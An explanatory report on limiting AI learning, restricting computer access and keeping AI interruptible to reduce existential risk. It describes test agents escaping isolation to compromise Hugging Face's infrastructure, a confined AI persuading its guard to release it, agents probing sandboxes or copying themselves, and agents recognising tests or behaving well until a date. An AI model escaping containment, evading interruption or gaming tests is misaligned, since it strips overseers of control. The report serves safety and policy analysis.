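# Limiting AI Learning and Computing Access, and Keeping Both Interruptible, as a Way to Reduce Existential Risk

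## What is the proposal, and what risk is it meant to reduce?

The proposal is that developers should restrict what an AI system can learn, especially after deployment, and what it can do on general-purpose computers, where it might write and run its own programs. Authorised people should also be able to interrupt both the learning and the computing at any moment. These measures are meant to reduce existential risk from AI, which is the risk of human extinction or of a global catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

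A company can meet any one of these demands without meeting the others. It can stop a model from learning but still give it a computer with an internet connection, or it can cut a system off from every network but let it keep learning. In either case, people may or may not be able to halt the system partway through a task. Evidence that one demand is workable is therefore little help in judging whether the others are.

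### The basic terms

A robot vacuum cleaner is an example of an agent, a system that chooses actions based on what it observes in order to reach a goal or earn reward. Its environment is whatever it acts on and observes, such as the floor and furniture. Reward is a number that scores its performance, such as one point for each patch of dirt it cleans. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and shifts its policy toward those that have earned more reward. If a neural network controls the vacuum, the policy is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and learning means changing those weights.

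*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a mathematical version of this picture that runs in discrete steps. At step t, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which contains a reward r(t) between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …, where γ is a constant and 0 ≤ γ < 1. The smaller γ is, the less later rewards count.

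For the vacuum, the three demands are easy to meet. The maker freezes the weights at the factory, so nothing the machine encounters in the house changes them. The vacuum runs on a small controller that can drive the motors and do little else. A button on the lid cuts the power. These demands are harder to meet for the systems that worry people. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes AI agents with direct access to code, file systems, browsers and outside services. Such an agent can take actions that an ordinary chatbot would only describe, and "off" may mean something different in each place where it is active.

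### The argument from irreversible harm

The case for the proposal rests on a scenario in which a capable AI system starts to act harmfully, perhaps because its goal was wrong or because someone misused it, and people notice and try to stop it. If they fail or succeed too late, nobody can undo the harm. For example, the system may have copied itself to machines nobody has listed, or helped to release something nobody can take back.

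Limits on learning make it less likely that a system picks up a dangerous ability after its makers last tested it. Limits on computing access reduce how much the system can reach before anyone notices a problem. Interruptibility lets people halt the learning or the access once they notice, and is most useful while the damage is still small.

An incident in July 2026 followed much of this sequence on a small scale. As Perez recounts, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They escaped onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face spotted the break-in and shut it down, but did not know who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. So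 people noticed and stopped the attack, but through the victim's defences rather than a switch controlled by the agents' operator.

The sequence also assumes that a system's effects will become noticeable before they become unacceptable, and that people who notice them will be able to prevent the worst. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early-2025 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, states this assumption openly, but no switch can guarantee it. It fails if damage comes very fast or out of sight, or if people hesitate. In February 2026 a man lay trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed a marked stop button, and he later died. Perez uses the case to show that stopping a machine takes more than a working button. An AI agent that plans ahead might also act against its own stop button, which an escalator does not do.

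### Where the ideas come from

No single founding text appears to set out the whole proposal. Its parts come from people working on different problems, some of whom would not accept the other parts.

The theory of interruption is the most exact of these parts. Laurent Orseau, then at Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, assumed that the designer had already given the agent a correct reward function. They asked how a person could interrupt the agent during learning without teaching it something unintended. They did not propose limits on learning. Their most general result instead concerns an ideal agent, too demanding for any real computer to run, that learns to act optimally across an enormous range of possible worlds. They offered this result as a counter-example to the worry that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down.

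Limiting learning could still help with interruption. Orseau and Armstrong point out that a designer can easily add an interruption mechanism once an agent has learned the best policy and stopped changing. The difficulty arises when people interrupt an agent that is still learning. Freezing a system's weights before release would therefore remove part of the problem, but the system could still adapt through stored notes and the text it is given.

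The proposal to limit learning has a separate history. Drexler (2015), in a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, discussed separating an AI's knowledge from its capability to learn as a way to reduce risk. A later forum post, *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, presents a similar idea in terms of control theory. An open-loop system carries out its plan without adjusting to the results, while a closed-loop system feeds the results back and can improve itself. The post proposes restricting AI that can modify its own behaviour without a human-in-the-loop training process. The reasoning is that a person who has to make each improvement has a chance to refuse. The author guesses, without giving a calculation, that such a moratorium "perhaps makes us 20% safer", and concedes that two open-loop systems can together form a closed loop and that human-led improvement can still end in a dangerous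 system. One reader objected that the proposal achieves safety by crippling the AI. The author agreed that it would reduce capabilities on purpose, and thought most AI safety policies did the same.

Scientists and public figures have since asked governments for a narrower rule that limits self-improvement rather than learning in general. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of 2025 gives a similar ban as an example, along with a "termination principle" that would prohibit AI that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of it. An international group of scientists, whose statement appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from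 China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, wanted any system that crosses a red line to be shut down along with all its copies. Under rules like these, a system could still learn a great deal if someone had approved it.

Proposals to keep AI inside a closed computer, and doubts about them, go back at least to the 1990s. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a recent version from Google DeepMind, covers groups of agents that together can do what no member can do alone. These agents would trade and cooperate in a space cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Data would enter through vetted gateways, and a person would check code, payments and messages before they had any effect outside.

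Two texts come close to combining every part of the proposal. One is *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan against extinction risk. A critic's post, *Note 1* (2024), lists the plan's safety conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a cap on general intelligence. The critic thought these conditions costly and the measures behind them unpopular. Replying to a similar complaint in the discussion of the plan, its writers said the ban on AIs improving AIs covers only systems "found" by mathematical optimisation, not code that people write by hand. A reader then asked whether this would cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. It seems that it would, since developers use optimisation to set a language model's weights.

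*Bounded AI might be viable* comes closer to the proposal on interruption. It proposes systems that are strong in one domain and too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, is an existing example. Interruptibility is a second layer of protection for cases where nobody is sure that the bounds are tight enough. The larger a system's possible effects, the stronger the assurance it needs. Bounding capabilities and effects is a looser idea than restricting learning or computer access. One objection to the essay, which applies to the whole proposal, was that restraint by some developers does not stop others from building something stronger. The reply was that useful bounded systems might change how people see the risks and benefits of going further, though it did not claim that this would be easy.

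### Two senses of "environment" and of "interruptible"

In the theory, a "computable environment" is any surroundings whose responses a computer program could generate from everything that has happened so far and the agent's latest action, such as a chessboard or a simulated warehouse. An open computing environment is a general-purpose computer on which an AI can run its own code, usually with a network connection. A warehouse robot may operate in a computable environment without having access to such a computer.

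A theorem that holds for all computable environments covers a wide range of possible worlds, but it does not show that giving an AI access to a computer is safe. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the interruption mechanism is a fixed part of the agent's design, and the agent's actions affect only the environment. On a real computer, the interruption mechanism may be another program, which an agent that can run code there may be able to interfere with.

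A system is interruptible, in the everyday sense, if authorised people can pause, redirect or stop it while it runs. Safe interruptibility is stricter and concerns what the agent learns from being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse, or 1 for the more important task of fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives 0. The robot is interruptible because the shutdown always works. But the simple average reward for going outside is 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, which gives the robot an unintended incentive to stay indoors.

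A safely interruptible robot would keep going out. Over time its policy would approach the one that would be best if no further interruptions were coming, so it would not learn to avoid or seek shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong achieve this partly by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour to an "interruption policy", such as standing still. They proved that some learning algorithms are already safely interruptible and that others need only a small change.

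Safe interruptibility is narrower than its name suggests. Yudkowsky (2017) stressed in *Interruptibility* that it governs what an agent learns from past interruptions and does not deal with an agent that foresees a shutdown and acts to prevent it. Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, distinguished interruptibility, which is about safe changes of policy, from corrigibility, which is about safe changes to an agent's values. "Safe" also does not mean that the halt itself does no damage. Perez notes that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent.

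### The working definition in 2026

The most useful current definition of interruptibility for practical purposes comes from an international meeting on AI safety that Singapore convened in May 2026. More than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, including people from leading AI companies and government institutes, worked on the resulting consensus. It treats interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing AI agents. Under this principle, an agent's operators can safely pause, redirect and stop it at any point and reverse what it has done, and the agent cannot tamper with the controls that make this possible.

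Reversing an agent's actions goes well beyond the everyday meaning of "interruptible". An agent that has deleted a company's files is fairly easy to halt, but recovering the files is harder. The consensus assigns reversal to whoever controls the computing environment where the agent runs. It also recommends that developers build the stop as a system-level privilege outside the agent's own reasoning, with milder steps available before full termination, such as slowing or isolating the agent.

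The definition allows an agent to learn from being stopped, so a system could satisfy it without being safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. Of the other nine principles, "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access its task needs) is close to the demand about open computers. None of the ten limits learning, and the consensus lists self-improving agents among its unsolved problems. Its guidance on agents covers systems that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It expressly excludes an agent that works exactly as built but pursues the wrong goal effectively, which is the main case in the existential argument.

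## What would it mean to limit what an AI can learn?

A language model can learn at four points. In initial training, a developer adjusts the weights of a new network, mostly by having it predict text from an enormous collection. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights further with a smaller set of examples or with rewards, for instance to make the model follow instructions. In continual learning, the weights keep changing after release, based on what happens when the model is used. The model can also adapt during a task without changing its weights, by using the text it is currently processing (its context) and notes it saved earlier.

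A limit could apply at any of these points, and so could an interruption, but a stop leaves different things behind at each.

| Where learning happens | What a stop halts | What it leaves behind | What undoing it takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training | Further changes to the weights | A partly trained model with everything it has learned so far | An earlier saved copy, or deleting the model |
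| Fine-tuning | Further changes to the weights | A model with some of the new habits | The copy from before fine-tuning |
| Continual learning | Further updates, though the system may keep working | Every update since release | A dated series of copies, and knowledge of when things went wrong |
| Adaptation within a task | The current run | Notes, files and programs the agent has already written | Clearing the context, then finding and deleting each stored item |

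Stopping a training run is technically easy, because training proceeds in small steps and an operator can end the program between any two of them. Undoing what the model has learned is harder. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, so an operator who dislikes what happened after step 10,000 can reload the copy from that step, but the model also loses everything useful it has learned since then. Removing one thing the model learned while keeping the rest is much harder, because training spreads its effects over many weights that also serve other purposes.

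On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Three days later, the company began restoring the previous version. It later explained that the update had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, which may have weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The rollback worked because the old version still existed and users noticed the change within days, but it could not undo advice the model had already given. If the change had been slower or harder to notice, OpenAI would also have had to work out which older version to trust.

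### What freezing the weights does

During training, a program has the network produce an output and measures the error. It then works out how a small change to each weight would affect that error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. To freeze the weights, the developer ends this loop, saves the final weights and loads copies onto servers that use them to compute outputs but never change them. If a user corrects the model's mistake, the correction therefore doesn't affect the answers the next user gets.

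The model's output is y = f(w, c), where w is the weights and c is the context. (Many systems add some randomness when choosing words, which makes no difference here.) Freezing the weights fixes w, but c still grows with every word the model reads or writes.

Suppose a company asks an agent with frozen weights to repair a program. The first attempt fails, the error message enters the context, and the agent uses it in the second attempt. The agent saves a note about what worked and writes a short script that carries out the repair. A week later, a fresh copy of the agent reads the note, runs the script and succeeds on the first try. By any ordinary standard the system has learned something, though its weights have not changed. An operator who wants the old behaviour back has to delete the note and the script, and if the agent had a network connection, copies may exist elsewhere.

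*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* identifies one problem with its own proposal as the fact that a system can look open-loop at the level of its weights but be closed-loop as a whole. One reader asked about a language model with a short context, no access to earlier prompts and no summaries passed between calls. The author agreed that such a model is open-loop "in a sense", and added that the difference is one of degree. The less feedback a system can respond to, the fewer chances it has to behave in ways that nobody saw in training.

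A developer could limit what an AI learns by capping the length of its context, wiping an agent's notes after each task, or keeping only notes that a person has approved. These limits make an AI less useful, since an agent that forgets everything overnight will struggle with a month-long project.

Freezing a model's weights still makes the model easier to oversee. People use the same weights that safety testers examined, so any new ability has to come through the context, stored files or tools. Much of that is text or code, which people and monitoring programs can inspect. A weight update changes billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model learned just by reading them.

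### Learning after release

Developers of large language models have usually frozen each version, collected data from its use, then trained and released a new one. The gap between versions can be very short. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit by rewarding suggestions that users accepted and penalising those they rejected. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next took between one and a half and two hours. Each version has frozen weights, but the series behaves much like a single system that learns on the job. Anyone who wanted to examine every version before release would have an hour or two for each.

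Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied how self-improving agents can go wrong through changes to their model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). Safety training weakened as agents accumulated memories of past tasks, and agents introduced security flaws when they made and reused tools. Memory, tools and workflow can all change while the model's weights stay frozen, so a rule that covered only weights would miss those changes.

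A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* sketched a more careful way for a chatbot to learn from its conversations. After each session, other programs would split the chatbot's responses into claims, pick out those with an agreed answer, research them and retrain the model on the results. The commenter recognized that the research is the weak point. If the system accepts a falsehood, it will use that falsehood to filter later training data, so it may never see the correction.

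The same commenter preferred a different design for robots. Each robot would send its sensor records to a central store, and the developer would use the whole fleet's records to build a simulation in which the robots could practice a task thousands of times. No robot would learn on the factory floor. The learning could still be harmful, but it would happen in one place, where people could test the result before sending it out and could stop the learning without stopping the robots.

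### Should every improvement need a human decision?

The argument for requiring a human decision, rather than letting a system run as a closed loop, is that the person can refuse. The post compares a nuclear "dead hand", which can launch missiles by itself, with a system in which a human must make the final decision. The second is safer even if the person nearly always follows the machine's advice.

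It is hard to say which systems such a rule would cover. One reader of *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argued that a chatbot is not a closed-loop system just because it reads its own earlier words. On this reader's definition, something has to evaluate the output against an objective, and the system has to act on that evaluation. This definition would exempt simple chatbots but still cover the agent in the repair example, because an error message is an evaluation and the agent changes its behaviour in response.

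Closed loops are also common in industry. A commenter pointed out that factories have run neural-network controllers since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and advanced heating systems use feedback too. Engineers limit how fast, how far and in which direction the controller may move a setting, instead of asking a person to approve each adjustment. These limits work when people know the safe range of a setting, such as the temperature in a reactor, but nobody knows a safe range for the weights of a large language model. Even a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour.

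The post acknowledges two further problems. The first is that no system is truly open-loop, since its outputs affect the world its inputs come from. The second is that a closed-loop system might pass for an open-loop one until it is too late to control it. The second problem is serious for any rule that relies on inspection, because inspectors would have to find the feedback before it had much effect.

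*Can We Align a Self-Improving AGI?*, a 2022 post from a training programme for alignment researchers, explains why even a careful human check might fail. Suppose an AI behaves well in every environment its makers can test, and they approve an upgrade. The upgraded system may then reach environments that neither it nor its makers could reach before, such as encrypted parts of the internet. The makers have good evidence that disaster is unlikely in familiar environments, but no data on how likely it is in the new ones. The post compares them to parents who send a well-behaved son to a college that nobody in the family knows anything about.

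The post's suggestions include keeping the research computers off every network and using specialised AI tools to explore the new environments first. According to the post, companies that are rushing will probably make those tools too powerful.

One commenter thought engineers had already solved much of this. Aircraft and hybrid cars have a "limp mode", in which a simple backup controller takes over when the main system reports a fault or its predictions keep failing. An AI could hand control to a simpler model in unfamiliar surroundings. The commenter would even allow constant automated upgrades to the models, as long as the component that compares them and chooses which one is in control is not upgraded automatically.

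Keeping the judge fixed while the learner changes is probably more workable than asking a person to approve everything. But the proposed alarm goes off when the AI predicts badly, so an AI that understood its new surroundings very well and used them for a harmful purpose would not trigger it. The fixed judge would also have to assess models increasingly more capable than those its designers had in mind.

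### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can let a medical product learn without reviewing each update. Since 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for software that uses AI, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan will generally need one.

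For example, a plan for software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanner models, and release the retrained version only if it misses no more bleeds than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. Training the software to find tumours as well would fall outside the plan, because it would give the device a new purpose. In effect, people approve a class of changes once, and each change within it then has to pass agreed tests. The guidance allows for updates installed automatically or by hand.

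The European Union's AI Act has looser wording on learning itself. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring and in many medical devices. If these systems keep learning after release, their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will feed into later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops, such as when a hiring program learns from its own past choices. The article does not forbid continual learning or require a person to approve each update. Much as in the American arrangement, changes that developers determined in advance and documented at the first official assessment do not require another one, because Article 43 does not count them as a "substantial modification".

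Both arrangements require someone to be able to list the permitted changes and test for any others. This is feasible for a program that only reads brain scans and can be tested on scans with known answers. It is much less feasible for a general-purpose model, because retraining it to write better code may also make it better at breaking into computers, and testers find only the abilities they look for. Advance approval therefore works best for narrow systems, which don't account for most of the existential risk.

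### AI that helps to build its successor

A company can freeze the weights of every model it releases and still have a learning loop, if each model writes code, filters training data and helps design experiments for the next. The series then improves, with AI doing a growing part of the work. The moratorium proposed in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* was aimed especially at AIs "used to either improve themselves or train other AIs".

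The best public evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

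The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what doubling the pace of overall progress would imply for the people involved. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation treats overall progress as the product of the efficiency of a company's methods and the computing power it uses for training, so their growth rates add up. If both were growing equally fast and only the methods sped up, the methods would have to improve three times as fast for the pace of overall progress to double.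 Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

To estimate how much more research labour this takes, Cotra assumes that labour (L) and computing power for experiments (K) matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × K). With K unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that tripling the rate takes about ten times the labour. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption about L and K. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

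People are still in the loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. But if a researcher now does ten days' work in one, the human decision in the closed-loop argument gets about a tenth of the time it used to. A person may still approve each step while understanding less and less of it.

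Another weakness of a rule that takes effect at some level of acceleration is that someone must notice when a company reaches that level. Anthropic's safety policy sets such a level at roughly a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

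In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI self-improvement. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. AI already helps with routine engineering, and future models might build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. To avoid that, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

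Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company is also postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

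These waits would probably delay advanced AI by weeks or months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI they already have, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. Both analyses draw on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

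Even so, these figures fall far short of Amodei's own aim. Amodei first called for a slowdown in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thought waiting periods were promising but wanted longer ones. Lifland would also cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and would prefer to pause that research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

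One advantage of a waiting period over a ban on closed loops is that nobody has to decide whether a system counts as closed-loop. Someone must still decide when a new model is "significantly" more capable, and whether a tool that finds bugs in training code serves safety or capability. The wait also ends on schedule, regardless of what testers have found, unless an agency extends it. Amodei would therefore give the government a separate power to block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.

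## Can an AI be kept out of open computing environments?

A developer can give an AI access to anything from a text box to a computer and a bank account. Suppose a bakery with twelve shops throws away a lot of unsold bread every evening and wants an AI to help it match how much it bakes to how much customers will buy.

If an AI can only give text answers, a bakery owner might paste last month's sales into a chat window and the AI might suggest baking fewer rye loaves on Mondays. Any harm has to pass through a person, who can ignore the advice but can also be persuaded by it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded the person guarding it to let it out. The paper also mentions a stricter design that answers only yes or no. The owner would then have to work out a baking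 plan through a series of yes-or-no questions.

The next step is to give the AI a fixed list of tools. The AI can look up the shops' sales, read the weather forecast and submit the next day's baking order, so it can do the job every night without the owner copying anything. It might order ten times too much dough, but the bakery can cap the order. Because a person wrote the list, a person can also check every action on it. But the AI can't do anything its designers didn't foresee.

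If the AI can run code in a sandbox with no network access, it can write a forecasting program, fit it to three years of sales and test it on a fourth year. That would probably work much better than looking up figures one at a time. A bad program could waste computing time or probe the sandbox for flaws. It could also contain a mistake that does no damage until the bakery starts using the program outside the sandbox.

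Limited network access lets the AI download statistical software and fetch flour prices from approved sites. But each of these connections could also carry customer records out and bring in instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page.

On an open machine with accounts and money, the AI can buy the flour, arrange for charities to collect leftover bread, rent more computing power and hire other AI agents to help. It could run the whole operation for months. It could also do most of the harm that a person with a computer and a bank card could do, but faster and in many places at once. If it copied itself to a rented server, switching off the bakery's computer would no longer stop it.

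Tomašev and colleagues call the conflict between safety and usefulness the "leakage problem". An agent is valuable because it can affect the world, and every channel that lets it do so is also a possible way out of the sandbox. A person can check what leaves, but a very capable system might manipulate that person or produce more than anyone could read. Companies that accept such restrictions may also lose business to rivals that don't.

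### Can one program check another for harm?

The biggest change in this range comes when the AI starts to write its own programs. The bakery can no longer list everything the AI might do, so it could use a checker to inspect each program and block the harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no checker can judge every program correctly.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly in every case. If such a procedure existed, called Halt, a programmer could use it to write another program, called Contrary. Contrary would read the code of any program and use Halt to find out whether that program would finish when given its own code as input. It would then loop forever if the answer was "finishes" and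 stop if the answer was "runs forever".

When Contrary runs on its own code, it loops forever if Halt predicts that it will finish, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halt to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. An author who reads the entry for their own book can always do the opposite.

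To apply this to harm, call the AI's program R and its input D, where D may describe the whole state of the world. A perfect checker, Harm(R, D), would always finish, returning "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" otherwise. A control program would run R only if the result was "false".

Take any program T and any input I, and build a program called HaltHarm that does two things in order:

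1. It runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. It runs HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

Running T hurts nobody, because T is sealed off, and HarmHumans starts only if T finishes. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem. No program can solve the halting problem in general, so Harm cannot exist, and the "harming problem" is undecidable.

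For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To tell whether HaltHarm was dangerous, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that no such number exists. It would also have to settle every other question that someone could turn into such a search.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program a computer can run, on inputs as complex as the world, and that at least one of the operations available to it would harm people. Containing the machine perfectly would therefore require the impossible checker. They conclude that, at best, people would have to accept a small but positive error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful.

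*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, traces the mathematics behind this to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that unless a question about what a program computes has the same answer for every program, no procedure can answer it for all programs. Melo and colleagues apply the theorem to whether an AI is aligned, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also builds on it.

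### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns a checker that must handle every possible program. CSER replies that engineers care about particular programs, many of which are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' illustrations has since shown that a particular case can be solved even when no general method exists. Among very simple theoretical computers with a given number of internal states, a "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before halting. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, about forty machines with five states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case completely, with a computer-checked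 proof.

Developers can also restrict the programs they allow. The Linux operating system accepts small add-on programs, called eBPF programs, into its core only after a verifier has shown that they will finish and stay within permitted memory. The verifier rejects some harmless programs because it cannot show that they are safe. This is compatible with the theorem, which rules out a checker that accepts every safe program and rejects every dangerous one. A checker can still reject every dangerous program if it also rejects many safe ones, though a checker that rejected everything would be useless.

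Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated and rejected the appeal to restricted programs. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, works for tasks such as scheduling trains. But they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that being able to run any program is different from running arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper can also follow any program, but people choose what to compute for reasons, and engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

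CSER seems right about what the theorem implies, but this is less reassuring than it might appear, because CSER also accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and that this is a serious source of risk. Even if the halting problem had a solution, no one could write a precise test for "harms people" that covers flour orders, let alone everything a superintelligence could do.

An operator can force a program to stop without predicting what it will do. Suppose the operator ends every program after an hour. If HaltHarm is still running T by then, HarmHumans never starts, whether or not T would eventually have finished. But if T finishes after one minute, HarmHumans can run for the remaining 59. The time limit restricts how long a program can act, but it doesn't restrict what the program does in that time. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021)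 lists the impossibility of containment as proved, but the impossibility of interruption as an open question outside limited assumptions.

Time limits also make a system easier to analyse. A language model always finishes computing its next word, because it performs a fixed amount of calculation. An earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model is no longer guaranteed to finish once a developer runs it in a loop until it signals that the job is done. A counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. A computer could then, in principle, answer every question about the system's behaviour on inputs of limited length.

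In practice, the computer would usually need far too long. An input of only 40 characters, stored as 320 bits, has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a "judge" program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The bakery could easily write a judge that rejects orders above 2,000 loaves. The hard part, as they acknowledge, is writing a judge that captures what people value, and a step counter does not help with that.

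### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

A limit can apply to an agent's actions instead of its computing steps. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes that regulators cap the number of actions an agent may take before a person has to step in. Osogami argues that designers can exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a weapon, but nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of individually harmless actions will be safe in combination.

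In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions it must stop or consult a person. If the bakery's agent had worked safely for long enough with a limit of 19 actions, the limit could rise to 20. A developer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences. Osogami intends these rules to slow the growth of agents' autonomy.

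A regulator could apply the rule without knowing the state of the world. Many earlier methods for limiting an agent's impact measure how much it has changed its surroundings, which works in a small simulated grid but not on the open internet, where the agent's actions are easier to record. The rule would also cover abilities that come from long reasoning during use, which thresholds based on training do not capture well. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

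Testing would provide weaker evidence than the rule suggests. An agent with 100 possible actions can form 10²⁰ different sequences of ten actions, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction. Osogami also warns that an agent might recognise a test, or behave well until a set date. If so, safe results from shorter sequences would be misleading.

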